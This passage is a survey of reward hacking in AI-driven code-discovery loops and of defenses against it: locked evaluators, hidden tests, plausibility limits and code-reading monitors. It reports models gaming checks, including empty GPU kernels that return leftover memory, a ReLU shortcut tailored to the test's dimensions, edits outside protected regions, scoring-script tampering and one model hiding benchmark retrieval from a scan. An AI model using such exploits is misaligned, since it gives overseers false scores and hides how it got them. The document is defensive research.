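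Other experiments with small models give very different hacking rates. *Steering RL Training* describes a coding setup in which a model can write its own evaluation function and pass it without solving the problem. It reports that Qwen 3 4B, a newer model, hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of cases before any training that rewarded hacking. The researchers take the low rate as a sign that the model learned the hacking they saw later, rather than being confused about the instructions. Differences between the models alone can't explain a gap as large as 0.09% to 50%, so the setup must matter a great deal.

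More capable models also cheat unprompted. *MALT* (2025), a dataset from METR, an organization that tests AI agents, includes unprompted reward hacking on METR's own software and research tasks. The agents in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment never looked at the test data, but a more capable proposer would probably behave differently. Poolside's coding agents, for example, searched the project history and the web for answers. The absence of leakage in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment therefore doesn't show that leakage is unlikely in other systems.

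The result for the evaluator lock carries over better to stronger models because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The harness discards any score the workspace reports and uses its own. A stronger model would get the same result unless it could reach the clean copy of the evaluator. The experiment didn't test that because it excluded attacks on the operating system.

### A missing check and an unenforced marker

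Atinafu and Cohen's episodes were single attempts, with no archive and no later turns. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened in an actual discovery loop when candidates could change too much and the evaluator checked too little.

The loop searched for ways to save memory in language models. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, which is a word or part of a word. For a long prompt, this store, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy determines which tokens' results to throw away. Each candidate in the loop was a short program that scored every token and returned a list of the tokens to keep. The evaluator measured how well a model with the reduced cache did on RULER, a benchmark for long prompts.

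In the hardest setting, a policy must discard 88% of the cache. With one test model, the researchers' best policy scored 84.6 in this setting, compared with 95.7 for the same model with its full cache.

Two of four other runs, each 500 iterations long, produced policies that seemed to score 95.6. The researchers were suspicious that a policy could discard most of the cache and lose almost nothing, so they checked which tokens the two policies kept. Both kept all of them. A code change had removed the final selection step, which cuts the ranked list of tokens to the permitted length. The evaluator never checked the list's length, so a policy that discarded nothing looked like the best one in the run. Once the researchers restored the step, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0.

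This was a loophole, since the evaluator ran exactly as written. The researchers fixed it by adding a check on the output. A policy that selects individual tokens must now return exactly the permitted number, without duplicates, and every entry must refer to a real token. The evaluator rejects violations as invalid instead of giving them a low score, so a candidate that keeps every token can't compete.

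The other incident involved code that the proposer should not have been able to change. The loop ran on OpenEvolve, an open-source framework modelled on AlphaEvolve. In a later version of the starting program, comments marked the scoring formula as the only editable part. The function that selects the tokens was outside the markers. According to a note in the code, the markers protected the logic.

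The researchers started three runs of 1,500 iterations with this program, allowing each up to a week on one GPU. Two stalled before saving anything. In the third, the best program at iteration 1,073 scored 90.7 in a slightly easier setting, about half a point below the researchers' best policy. At iteration 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 took the lead. The proposer had rewritten the selection function and removed the same final step as before, and the evaluator had again accepted a list of the wrong length.

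OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers around the editable block. The proposer submits an edit as a piece of text to find and its replacement. In version 0.5.1, which the researchers used, the function that applies the edit doesn't check whether the text is inside the block, and no other code rejected the edit. Poudel and colleagues add that the default prompt never mentioned the markers, although elsewhere in the paper they say the prompt asked for changes to the editable block. Earlier in the same run, another edit outside the markers had reduced a data structure from 22 fields to 5.

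Poudel and colleagues threw out the final program and reported the one from iteration 1,073. That was the right decision, because the later score measured an uncompressed cache. But the reported program was chosen afterwards from the only run that finished, so the researchers call the result suggestive. The loop itself had dropped the earlier program, and its best score was false for the last 236 iterations.

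In both incidents, people found the exploit after it had worked. They had an unusually clear warning, because the false scores almost equaled the score of an uncompressed cache, which is a natural ceiling. A policy that kept 30% of the tokens when it should have kept 12% would also have had an unfair advantage, but its score might have passed for a real improvement. The length check would catch that policy as easily as one that keeps everything.

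The researchers propose a fix of about ten lines for OpenEvolve, which would reject any edit whose target is outside the editable block. They would also add a sentence about the markers to the prompt and a check for output of the wrong length to the evaluator. They also advise using a stronger reasoning model as the proposer, because it is more likely to respect a boundary that the software doesn't enforce. This may reduce accidents, but a builder who has the ten-line fix doesn't need to rely on a stronger model to respect the boundary.

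Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes the code around the editable block as immutable, and by default the prompt includes only the block. A model that isn't shown the surrounding code is unlikely to edit it by accident. But it also has less information about how its code fits into the program, and the documentation recommends showing the whole program for complex structural problems.

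### Small edits and whole-file rewrites

The form of an edit also seems to affect how often candidates cheat. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenEvolve and two similar frameworks on ten problems in computer systems research. It compared diffs, which change selected parts of a program, with rewrites of the whole file. Reward hacking was more frequent and harder to spot with whole-file rewrites.

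They give two examples. In one task, the candidate decides which GPUs should run which models, and the program has a limit on GPU memory. A whole-file rewrite deleted the variable that held the limit. This caused an error, but the rewritten program caught it and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. In the other task, the candidate has to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud providers. A rewrite left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%.

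Both cases fit a simple explanation. When a model rewrites a whole file, it has to reproduce every line that should stay the same, and a constraint disappears if the model leaves it out. In a diff, unedited lines stay in place, so removing a constraint takes a specific edit, which is also easier for a person or a program to notice.

Cheng and colleagues argue that diffs would have made the memory limit impossible to change, because it could sit outside the editable block. This was not true of the version of OpenEvolve that Poudel and colleagues used, where the proposer was submitting diffs when it rewrote the selection function outside the editable block. Diffs make such a change less likely, but only a check in the code that applies them can rule it out.

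Cheng and colleagues don't report how many candidates cheated under either method, so their results don't show whether diffs cut the cheating rate by a tenth or by nine tenths. Diffs plausibly reduce cheating, and restricting edits takes little effort to try.

A search that makes only small changes stays close to its starting program, so it produces less variety. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with diffs and switching to whole-file rewrites when the search needs more structural diversity. Before switching, the builder should move everything the proposer doesn't need to change into files that the proposer can't write to. This works even if the framework ignores its own markers, because rewriting one file can't delete a limit in another.

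### Restoring the settings at run time

For some problems, restricting edits to a small block would rule out most of the interesting solutions. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time. Improvements can come from almost anywhere in the training program. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) therefore lets the proposer modify any part of the program and relies on the harness to restore the important parts.

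The measure of accuracy is the validation loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting text it wasn't trained on. To count, a program has to reach a loss of 3.28. Without protection, a candidate could meet the target by testing itself on easier text or by redefining the loss. The harness prevents this by injecting its own values when it runs the candidate, whatever the candidate's code contains:

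- the exact portion of the data for training
- the exact portion for validation, and the length of the text sequences in it
- the function that calculates the loss

The harness also prevents changes to the masks, which control what text the model can use when it predicts a token. Without the masks, a candidate could let the model see the token it is supposed to predict.

Real progress was still possible under these restrictions. In a run of about 900 programs, the best one trained the model in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the existing record. Its main idea was to store some of the model's larger matrices at lower numerical precision.

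Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the injected loss function prevents the loop from discovering a better way to calculate the loss, because the harness discards every change to that calculation, good or bad. They suggest that a future version could accept a new loss function after verifying that it is equivalent to the original. That would take more work than overwriting the function, and the verification would become part of the evaluator.

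Jin and colleagues don't report how often a candidate had changed one of the protected values, so their results don't show whether the injection blocked any cheating or just overwrote values that were already correct. A harness could detect such changes by comparing the candidate's values with its own before overwriting them. It could then flag a candidate that had swapped the validation data, which would be useful to know even though the swap had no effect.

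### Keeping the scorers on the host

A loop that evolves agents needs a more elaborate separation, because the proposer has to study how earlier agents failed. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around such a loop. The candidate is the software around a language model, including its prompts, tools and control code. The model that uses this software to attempt the tasks stays the same, so a better score has to come from better software.

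The proposer has a shell and web access, and it can read the logs, scores and expected answers for 160 validation tasks. This information helps it diagnose failures, but it could also copy the answers into the next candidate. Huang and colleagues handle this risk by giving each part of the system different access.

| Part | What it can read | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer | Validation tasks, answers, scores and logs | The candidate's code and its own scratch folder |
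| Candidate during a test | A read-only copy of its own code and the task, without the answer or scoring details | A fresh workspace for that task |
| Host | Everything, including 448 held-out tasks | Scores, the list of tasks and the count of evaluations used |

The scorers run on the host, where neither the proposer nor the candidate can edit them. The held-out tasks are not in the sandboxes at all, which is a stronger protection than blocking read access to a file stored there. The host runs these tasks only after the proposer has finished and the candidate's code is frozen, and it sends no results back to the proposer.

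The separation doesn't fully prevent leakage on the validation tasks, since the proposer could still write answers it has seen into the candidate's code. Huang and colleagues scan the code and logs for this. Even if the scan missed some leaked answers, answers to the 160 validation tasks wouldn't help with the 448 different tasks used for the final score, so that score would be much harder to inflate than the scores that guide the search.

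Huang and colleagues ran the benchmark with nine models from 2026 as proposers. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the held-out score from 29.7 to 46.3, so the restrictions didn't prevent useful work. An audit of the full logs found that one model, MiniMax M3, had tried to hide from an automatic scan that it was retrieving benchmark material. The researchers set the affected scores to zero and recalculated the model's result.

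That case concerns material from outside the system, and the paper reports no attempt to change the scorers. Huang and colleagues' design and the Infinity Machine both keep their scorers outside the container. This arrangement is sound, and Atinafu and Cohen's results suggest that it would work, but neither system has a recorded failed attack on its scorers.

### A locked evaluator can still be wrong

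Locking the evaluator stops tampering but doesn't close loopholes in it. The first KV-cache incident would still have happened with any of the five locks, because the evaluator had no length check.

Cheng and colleagues ran into the same problem in a task on large models made up of many smaller networks, called experts. Candidates had to spread the experts' work evenly across GPUs. One balanced it very well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which left little work to spread. The researchers had to change the evaluator so that every expert received at least one copy. Loops that write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips, have had similar trouble with their tests.

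A scoring formula can also be wrong even when no check is missing. Jin and colleagues rank candidates in the archive by multiplying the average time per training step by the final validation loss, where a lower score is better. Suppose a candidate halves the step time but its loss rises from 3.28 to 5. Its score falls to about 76% of the original (0.5 × 5 / 3.28), so it ranks as a clear improvement although its model falls far short of the target. Jin and colleagues avoid a false record by checking the loss separately before they count a result. The formula could still steer the search towards fast programs that train poor models, and injecting the correct loss function would not change that.

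Locking the evaluator can prolong a mistake, because a proposer that finds a bug in it can't fix it. It makes sense to give the proposer a way to report the bug, such as a notes file that a person reads. When someone fixes the evaluator, the harness should rescore the candidates already in the archive. Otherwise a false score from the old version can keep steering the search.

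## What if the evaluator is untouched but its test has a loophole?

Outside readers found the best-known loophole in a discovery loop in February 2025, when they ran programs that the loop's builders had published as correct and fast. Some of the programs skipped work they were supposed to do. The evaluator had passed them while running exactly as written.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop from Sakana AI, one of the groups behind the AI Scientist, that writes GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. A language model translates an operation from PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, into a CUDA kernel, and the harness compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's. If the two agree within a small tolerance, the kernel counts as correct and the loop tries to make it faster. A mix of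 four models proposes new versions from a prompt containing up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. The score is the speed-up, PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's.

Lange and colleagues tested the loop on KernelBench, a set of 250 such tasks. They reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52× on those tasks and 1.34× on all 250. They reported speed-ups of 50× or more for a few operations. The publicity focused on the largest speed-ups, as the title of *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) suggests.

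Readers who tried the kernels got different results. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the original code was subtly wrong.

Sakana AI confirmed the problem within days. In a statement that Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, the company thanked a reader with the username main_horse and explained that some kernels had escaped the correctness check by exploiting how the evaluator used memory. It said this had happened in "a number of cases", which leaves open how many of the 186 speed-ups were false. It said the loop had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, reported that it had made its evaluation and timing code more robust, and promised a revised paper.

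The newsletter Import AI (2025) compared the exploit to a system marking its own homework. The comparison fits the exploit's effect, although the kernels did not change the evaluation code. The correctness check missed the exploit, but outsiders could find it because Sakana AI had published the kernels. The release contained more than 17,000 kernels labelled as verified, presumably by the same check.

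### How an empty kernel passes

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark, describes an exploit that fits the company's mention of memory. A kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the correct answer.

Suppose the task is to double four numbers and the input is 1, 2, 3, 4.

1. The evaluator runs PyTorch's version. The GPU writes 2, 4, 6, 8 into a block of memory.
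2. The evaluator copies the answer somewhere safe and releases the block. Releasing a block makes it available again but doesn't erase it.
3. The candidate asks for space for four numbers and gets the same block.
4. The candidate returns the block without writing anything to it.
5. The evaluator reads 2, 4, 6, 8 from the block, compares it with the saved answer and finds no difference.

The empty kernel now counts as correct and is very fast. If PyTorch takes 1 millisecond and the kernel takes 0.01 milliseconds, the speed-up is 100.

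A tighter tolerance would not help, because the leftover answer is exactly right. Random inputs don't help either if the evaluator gives both programs the same ones. The evaluator has to make sure that the right answer isn't in memory when the candidate starts. It can run the candidate before PyTorch's version, or fill the free memory with invalid values first. It can also give the candidate different numbers from the ones it gave PyTorch's version, such as 5, 6, 7, 8, so that the leftover 2, 4, 6, 8 is wrong.

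Wafer, a startup that works on GPU kernels, describes a related failure on AMD chips. A kernel that needed more on-chip memory than the chip allows failed silently, and its output depended on whatever was stored at the overflowed address. The company's evaluator now runs each kernel repeatedly and rejects it if the outputs differ by even one bit. It also clears cached memory between timing runs. The repeat test can catch failures that vary from run to run, but an empty kernel would pass if the same correct answer were left in memory every time.

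### Four common exploits and their repairs

KernelBench v0.1 lists four exploits that kernel-writing models commonly use. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab suggests general fixes, such as more varied inputs, but no specific fix for each exploit. The fixes below follow from how each exploit works.

| Exploit | Why the kernel passes | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The candidate calls a ready-made library routine and contains no CUDA code of its own | The output is right, and the evaluator doesn't check what produced it | Scan the source for forbidden calls |
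| The candidate contains a CUDA kernel but never uses it | A simple scan finds the CUDA code it expects | Empty the kernel and run the program again, to see if the output changes |
| The kernel does nothing and returns leftover memory | The memory still holds the reference answer | Overwrite the memory before the candidate runs |
| The clock stops before the GPU finishes, or times a different queue of work | The output is right but the measured time is too short | Wait for all work on the chip to finish before stopping the clock |

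*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies the first two repairs to kernels written in Triton, another language for GPU programming. Its harness scans the source, then runs the program normally and again with the kernel emptied. If both runs give the same output, the kernel didn't produce the result. On Nvidia hardware, a profiler also confirms that a Triton kernel ran. These checks caught 13 submissions when models had one attempt per task, and 30 when they had five. Some of the submissions simply called the routine they were supposed to replace. The benchmark counts an operation as solved only if the code passes these checks.

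The emptied-kernel test can also wrongly flag a legitimate kernel. If the second run gets the memory block that holds the first run's output, the kernel will seem to have done nothing. Overwriting the memory between runs prevents this error.

Some KernelBench tasks themselves needed repair. METR had earlier filtered out 43 of them, some because their output barely changed with the input. A candidate can pass such a task by returning a constant. Other tasks finished so quickly that the fixed cost of starting a kernel dominated the measurement. The lab enlarged them, which raised the time for one simple operation from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. It still recommends that people inspect any high-scoring kernel, because models keep finding new exploits after it patches the known ones.

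### What hidden tests found in KernelBench

Fixing a known exploit does little against one that nobody has seen. A hidden test is a more general defense, because a candidate tailored to the inputs the proposer knows about will probably fail on others.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added hidden tests to KernelBench and ran seven recent models on it. The clearest exploit was in a task called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The benchmark's visible test used only numbers between 0 and 1, for which the right output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions of the benchmark's test, for a reported 374-fold speed-up. For any other dimensions, the program ran a proper ReLU kernel.

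Zhang and colleagues used four hidden tests whose inputs had the same dimensions but different values: the original numbers, and those numbers multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel has to pass all four to count as correct. The negative numbers exposed the ReLU shortcut. A hidden test with inputs of different dimensions would have missed it, because a change in dimensions makes the kernel run the real computation.

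Under the original rules, GPT-5.5's average speed-up was 1.43. Under the stricter rules it was 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, and no other model did better. Most of this drop came from a PyTorch setting called TF32, not from hidden tests. TF32 speeds up matrix multiplication on modern chips but slightly reduces precision. The original benchmark had left it off for PyTorch, so a kernel could seem much faster just by using it.

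The hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17 on tasks with a single operation, but only from 0.88 to 0.85 on tasks that chain several operations. On the chained tasks, the fairer baseline had already lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88.

| Change that affected the problem | Problems, out of 250 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden tests only | 29 | 11.6% |
| Fairer baseline only | 53 | 21.2% |
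| Both | 6 | 2.4% |
| Neither | 162 | 64.8% |

For 14% of problems, a kernel from at least one of the seven models passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. This is not a rate of cheating, because some of those kernels contained honest mistakes. In one, GPT-5.5 had used a formula for variance that subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and the rounding errors were harmless on the visible inputs but large on the scaled ones. A kernel with such an error should fail even if the mistake was honest.

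Language models read the code of 453 fast kernels that had passed the hidden tests, and people checked what the models flagged, which revealed four more exploits. The prompt had contained the test inputs and their dimensions. When Zhang and colleagues removed this information and generated the four kernels again, the exploits no longer worked. This is an easy precaution for any loop, although there is sometimes a legitimate reason to tailor a kernel to the dimensions it will handle.

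### Measuring reward hacking by the gap

If a loop raises the visible score and the hidden score stays where it was, the search has improved the measurement and not the work. A builder can put a number on this:

gap = gain on visible tests − gain on hidden tests

The formula compares gains because one set of tests may be harder than the other. A gap of zero means the whole improvement carries over to new tests.

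*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, applied this idea on a large scale. Agents repeatedly tried to improve programs using feedback from a public set of tests, while the researchers also scored the programs on a set hidden from the agents. The researchers ran three frontier models in five agent configurations and analyzed thousands of trajectories, which are records of an agent's successive attempts. They counted an optimization as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the hidden one.

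By this measure, 73.8% of optimizations on KernelBench were reward hacking, as were 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. The rate rose with run length, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, which matters for discovery loops that run for hundreds or thousands of turns.

These rates probably overstate deliberate cheating. A kernel tuned to the sizes in the public tests may really be faster at those sizes but no faster at others. An agent that keeps the best of many noisy measurements will also tend to keep lucky ones. The result is equally disappointing for someone who wants a program that works on new inputs, whatever the cause.

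Zhao and colleagues tried one mitigation, which they call retrospection, in which the agent stops to criticize its own work, either at random moments or after a large jump in the public score. This lowered the rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It did not consistently lower the rate on ALE-Bench, and in some settings the rate went up. Self-critique evidently cannot replace the held-back tests.

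*SpecBench* (2026) extends this study to longer coding tasks. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), *SpecBench* found that the gap widens as tasks get longer and more complex.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports a more encouraging result. Its loop evolves agents and selects them by a numeric grade, which could easily have favored agents that inflate their scores. The researchers measured reward hacking on kernel tasks that played no part in the selection and found that it declined along the lineage. They could not tell which changes to the agents were responsible. The result covers only one lineage and one family of tasks, but it is evidence against the idea that selecting agents by score must make them better at cheating.

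### A perfect score on 30 tasks

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, October 2026) reports an extreme case from a loop that evolves coding agents by improving the software around a fixed language model. Each task removes a piece of code from a real software project, and the agent has to replace it with code that passes the project's tests and resists a known attack. The loop uses 30 tasks for its search. Another 60 tasks, half with familiar types of bug and half with unfamiliar ones, stay hidden from both the proposer and the selection rule.

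In one variant, the proposer could read the grader's raw error output, and the loop accepted any new agent that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. This variant scored 100% on the search tasks, up from 46.7% for the starting agent. When Yu and colleagues read the winning agent's work, they found that its code wasn't secure.

The agent had not edited the grader. Each evaluation ran in a container without network access, and the harness restored the scoring files after every change. In a separate trial with these protections deliberately turned off, the agent edited the scoring script and again got 100%. The protections were therefore useful, but a test of 30 known attacks was still not a good measure of security in general.

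Yu and colleagues give no score for the variant on unseen tasks, but they describe the security that carried over as "nothing". A different agent in the same paper, which the loop had rewritten as a single block, scored 35.0% on the 60 unseen tasks, below the starting agent's 43.3%.

The paper's main comparison has figures for all three sets of tasks, so readers can calculate the gap. Yu and colleagues ran the released code of the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same problem, using one score that combined function and security.

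| Agent | Search tasks | Unseen, familiar bugs | Unseen, unfamiliar bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 46.7% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 60.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 13.3 points on the search tasks. On the unseen tasks, it gained about one task in one set and lost about one in the other, so the gap between search and unseen gains is roughly 13 points. Its agents had written the search tasks into their own code. One assumed that every bug was a particular kind of memory error in text decoding, which was true often enough in the 30 search tasks for the loop to keep it.

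Harmony Harness gained at least as much on the unseen tasks as on the search tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to a step in their loop that looks for assumptions about particular tasks and removes them or moves them to a separate folder. Each set has 30 tasks, so one task is worth 3.3 points and only large differences are meaningful.

### How feedback wears out a hidden test

A hidden test is reliable only as long as its results don't influence the search. Suppose a loop has produced 100 candidates, each of which would solve half of all possible tasks, and the builder picks the one with the best score on 30 hidden tasks. By luck alone, the winner will solve about 22 of them, or 73%. That score is 23 points too high, even though no candidate has cheated and the proposer has seen nothing of the test.

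The effect grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of tasks. The table gives the winner's expected score when every candidate's true rate is 50%. The larger task set is the same size as the held-out part of Evo-Bench.

| Candidates compared | 30 hidden tasks | 448 hidden tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 64% | 54% |
| 100 | 73% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 58% |

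A hidden test becomes less useful sooner if the proposer is told the results. Zhang and colleagues gave each model a single turn per kernel, and they warn that in a loop, a model told which hidden test its kernel failed could write a special case for that test and leave the underlying bug in place. Even a pass-or-fail result reveals up to one bit per turn, and a loop may run for a thousand turns. Publication has a similar effect, because the four hidden tests in KernelBench-Verified are simple multiplications whose descriptions are now public and could end up in a model's training data.

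The proposer needs some information to improve, so giving it less feedback can hold it back. Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of feedback detail in a task about renting cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. The loop cut costs by 7.7% when its feedback was only an average score, by 13.0% when it got details of the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2% when it got a full breakdown of every scenario. Cheng and colleagues attributed the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting. All of this feedback came from tests that the loop was meant to learn from, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of keeping tests secret.

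A builder can protect a hidden test by using three sets of tests. The proposer gets detailed feedback from the first set. The harness uses the second to choose between candidates, without reporting the results to the proposer. The builder uses the third only once, after the search is over. The Infinity Machine's private scores serve a similar purpose.

New tests are even better where they are easy to make. For a GPU kernel, the harness can generate fresh random inputs on every turn and use PyTorch to compute the correct outputs. This keeps the proposer from memorizing the inputs, but it can still exploit whatever they have in common, such as all being positive. For repairs to real software, every new test takes human work, so the builder has to limit use of the existing ones.

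### Loopholes that a hidden test misses

A hidden test helps only if the exploit depends on the visible inputs. Some loopholes work on any input because the scoring leaves something out.

In three KernelBench tasks, the operations cancel out, so the right answer is always zero. A program that returns zeros without calculating anything passes every hidden test and can achieve a measured speed-up of 30 to 200 times. Zhang and colleagues excluded these tasks. To check for others, they ran every reference program on several random inputs and looked for outputs that never changed.

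The load balancer in Cheng and colleagues' study that gave zero weight to 97% of a model's experts is a similar case. The balance score was the average load on a GPU divided by the load on the busiest one. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all GPUs carry the same load, even if they carry almost none. Testing on hidden workloads with the same formula would have produced the same high score. The researchers later added the missing requirement that each expert have at least one copy. They don't say how they noticed the problem. In another of their tasks, which involved teams of AI agents, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and still scored well.

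They advise combining several measures, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and adding tests designed to break a candidate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests that could help with cyberattacks. The probes are small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini models. Their score also combined measures, counting both false alarms and missed attacks, so a probe couldn't get the best score by never raising an alarm.

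That score still covered only part of the task, because a working probe also has to handle very long prompts. Training on long prompts takes more than ten times as much compute, so the AlphaEvolve search would have needed far more compute too. The team trained on shorter prompts and kept the long ones for the final test, which shared no prompts with the training or validation data. AlphaEvolve's design beat the baseline probes. Compute limits often force a loop to search with a score that leaves out part of the task, and the final test then needs to include that part.

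### Planned tests and suspicious results

Builders have found loopholes in two ways. One is to search for them deliberately, as with KernelBench-Verified's hidden tests and KernelGenBench's emptied-kernel runs. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Frontier models given only the task description could cheat on 323 of them, or 16%. Builders can run an audit like this before the loop starts, when a loophole has not yet done any harm.

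The other way to discover an exploit is to notice a result that looks too good. The AI CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups came to light when readers doubted the claims and ran the code. The KV-cache policies that kept every token were discovered because their scores nearly matched those of an uncompressed cache. Harmony Harness's perfect 100 is probably another example. This method depends on someone paying attention, and it is more likely to catch exploits with very high scores. A false speed-up of 1.5 would have looked ordinary among the AI CUDA Engineer's results, whose median was 1.52.

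Plausibility limits make part of this suspicion automatic. For a GPU kernel, the limit comes from the hardware. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works through an example, the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 chip:

- The arithmetic takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. The chip's peak rate is about 990 trillion per second, so this needs at least 0.138 milliseconds.
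- The chip has to read two matrices and write one, about 96 megabytes in all. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this needs at least 0.029 milliseconds.

The kernel can't finish before the slower of the two, so any measured time below 0.138 milliseconds is wrong. Real kernels rarely get close to the limit, and the lab advises inspecting any that do.

The same calculation would have caught the ReLU shortcut. The test input has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers of 4 bytes each, or about 6.4 gigabytes, and the kernel has to read that much and write as much again. Zhang and colleagues used an H200 chip, which moves 4.8 terabytes per second, so a kernel that does the whole computation needs at least 2.7 milliseconds. A real speed-up of 374 would mean that PyTorch takes about a second, but the Stanford lab measured PyTorch's ReLU at about 7 milliseconds on the slower H100.

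A limit on running time is better than a limit on speed-up, because a large speed-up can be genuine. Suppose the reference program multiplies a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, as if it were full. For matrices with 4,096 rows, a kernel that skips the zeros does 4,096 times fewer multiplications. The AI CUDA Engineer reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for operations including diagonal matrix multiplication, and for that operation the size of the speed-up alone doesn't make the result suspect.

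Circle packing also has a limit on its score, which is the sum of the radii of 26 circles in a square of area 1. The circles can't cover more than the square, so if their radii are r₁ to r₂₆, then π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size, so it can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. The harness can check this in one line of code and keep any candidate above the limit out of the archive. But AlphaEvolve's real result was 2.635, so a false score of 2.64 would pass this check and look like a new record unless the harness also correctly tested whether the circles overlap.

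## Can a second model that reads the code catch exploits?

Recognizing a false score that looks plausible requires reading the program that produced it. People can't read every candidate program when a loop generates thousands, so some builders use a second model to read the code and monitor for exploits.

A second model that reads the code can catch exploits that tests miss. In KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read kernels that had already passed the hidden tests. One kernel was supposed to compare about a billion predictions with their targets and return the average error, but it paired nearly every prediction with the wrong target. The test data were random, so the average was almost the same, and the kernel passed all four hidden tests. Both models found the wrong index.

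### Where a monitor can sit

A monitor can read a candidate before it runs, or after the evaluator has scored it but before it enters the archive.

| | Before the candidate runs | After scoring, before storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence available | The code, the parent's code and the task | The same, plus the score, running time, output and logs |
| What a correct flag saves | The cost of the run and any damage it would do | The turns that would have built on a false score |
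| What a wrong flag loses | A candidate whose real score nobody learns | A candidate with a known score, which somebody can still rescue |

Checking the code before it runs makes sense when running a candidate is expensive or risky. But some exploits are hard to recognize from the code alone. A kernel that returns leftover memory looks much like one with an ordinary bug until the evaluator scores it as correct and 100 times faster than PyTorch. A monitor that reads the code after evaluation can use that result, but the sandbox has to handle whatever the candidate does while it runs. At either point, correctly flagging an exploit keeps the search from building new candidates on it.

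Reading code uses tokens, so a builder may want the second model to read only the candidates that score well enough to become parents, because an exploit that scores badly does little harm in the archive.

### What the monitor flagged in Vesper

Vesper, the circle-packing system, runs its monitor after scoring. The monitor is a separate agent session that reads each candidate, and Vesper excludes any it flags from the pool of possible parents.

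Ishibashi and colleagues tested this with two proposers, GPT-5.2-Codex and the cheaper, weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. They ran each with and without the monitor, and with and without access to records of past trials. Each of the eight conditions had two runs of 40 million tokens. The monitor was always GPT-5.1-Codex-mini.

| Proposer | Monitor | Past trials | Candidates per run | Flagged | Highest raw score | Best score up to 3 |
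| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | Yes | 742 | – | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | No | 452 | – | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | On | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | On | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
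| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Off | Yes | 90 | – | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Off | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

Some of the stronger model's candidates scored above ten billion. They must have exploited the evaluator, since 26 circles in a unit square can't score as high as 2.9. With the monitor on, no such score survived. The monitor caught the exploits during the run, early enough to protect the archive.

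Ishibashi and colleagues don't describe the exploits behind the giant scores. Vesper's starting branch holds the evaluation code alongside the algorithm, so some of the exploits may have tampered with the evaluator. A locked evaluator would have prevented that tampering without a monitor.

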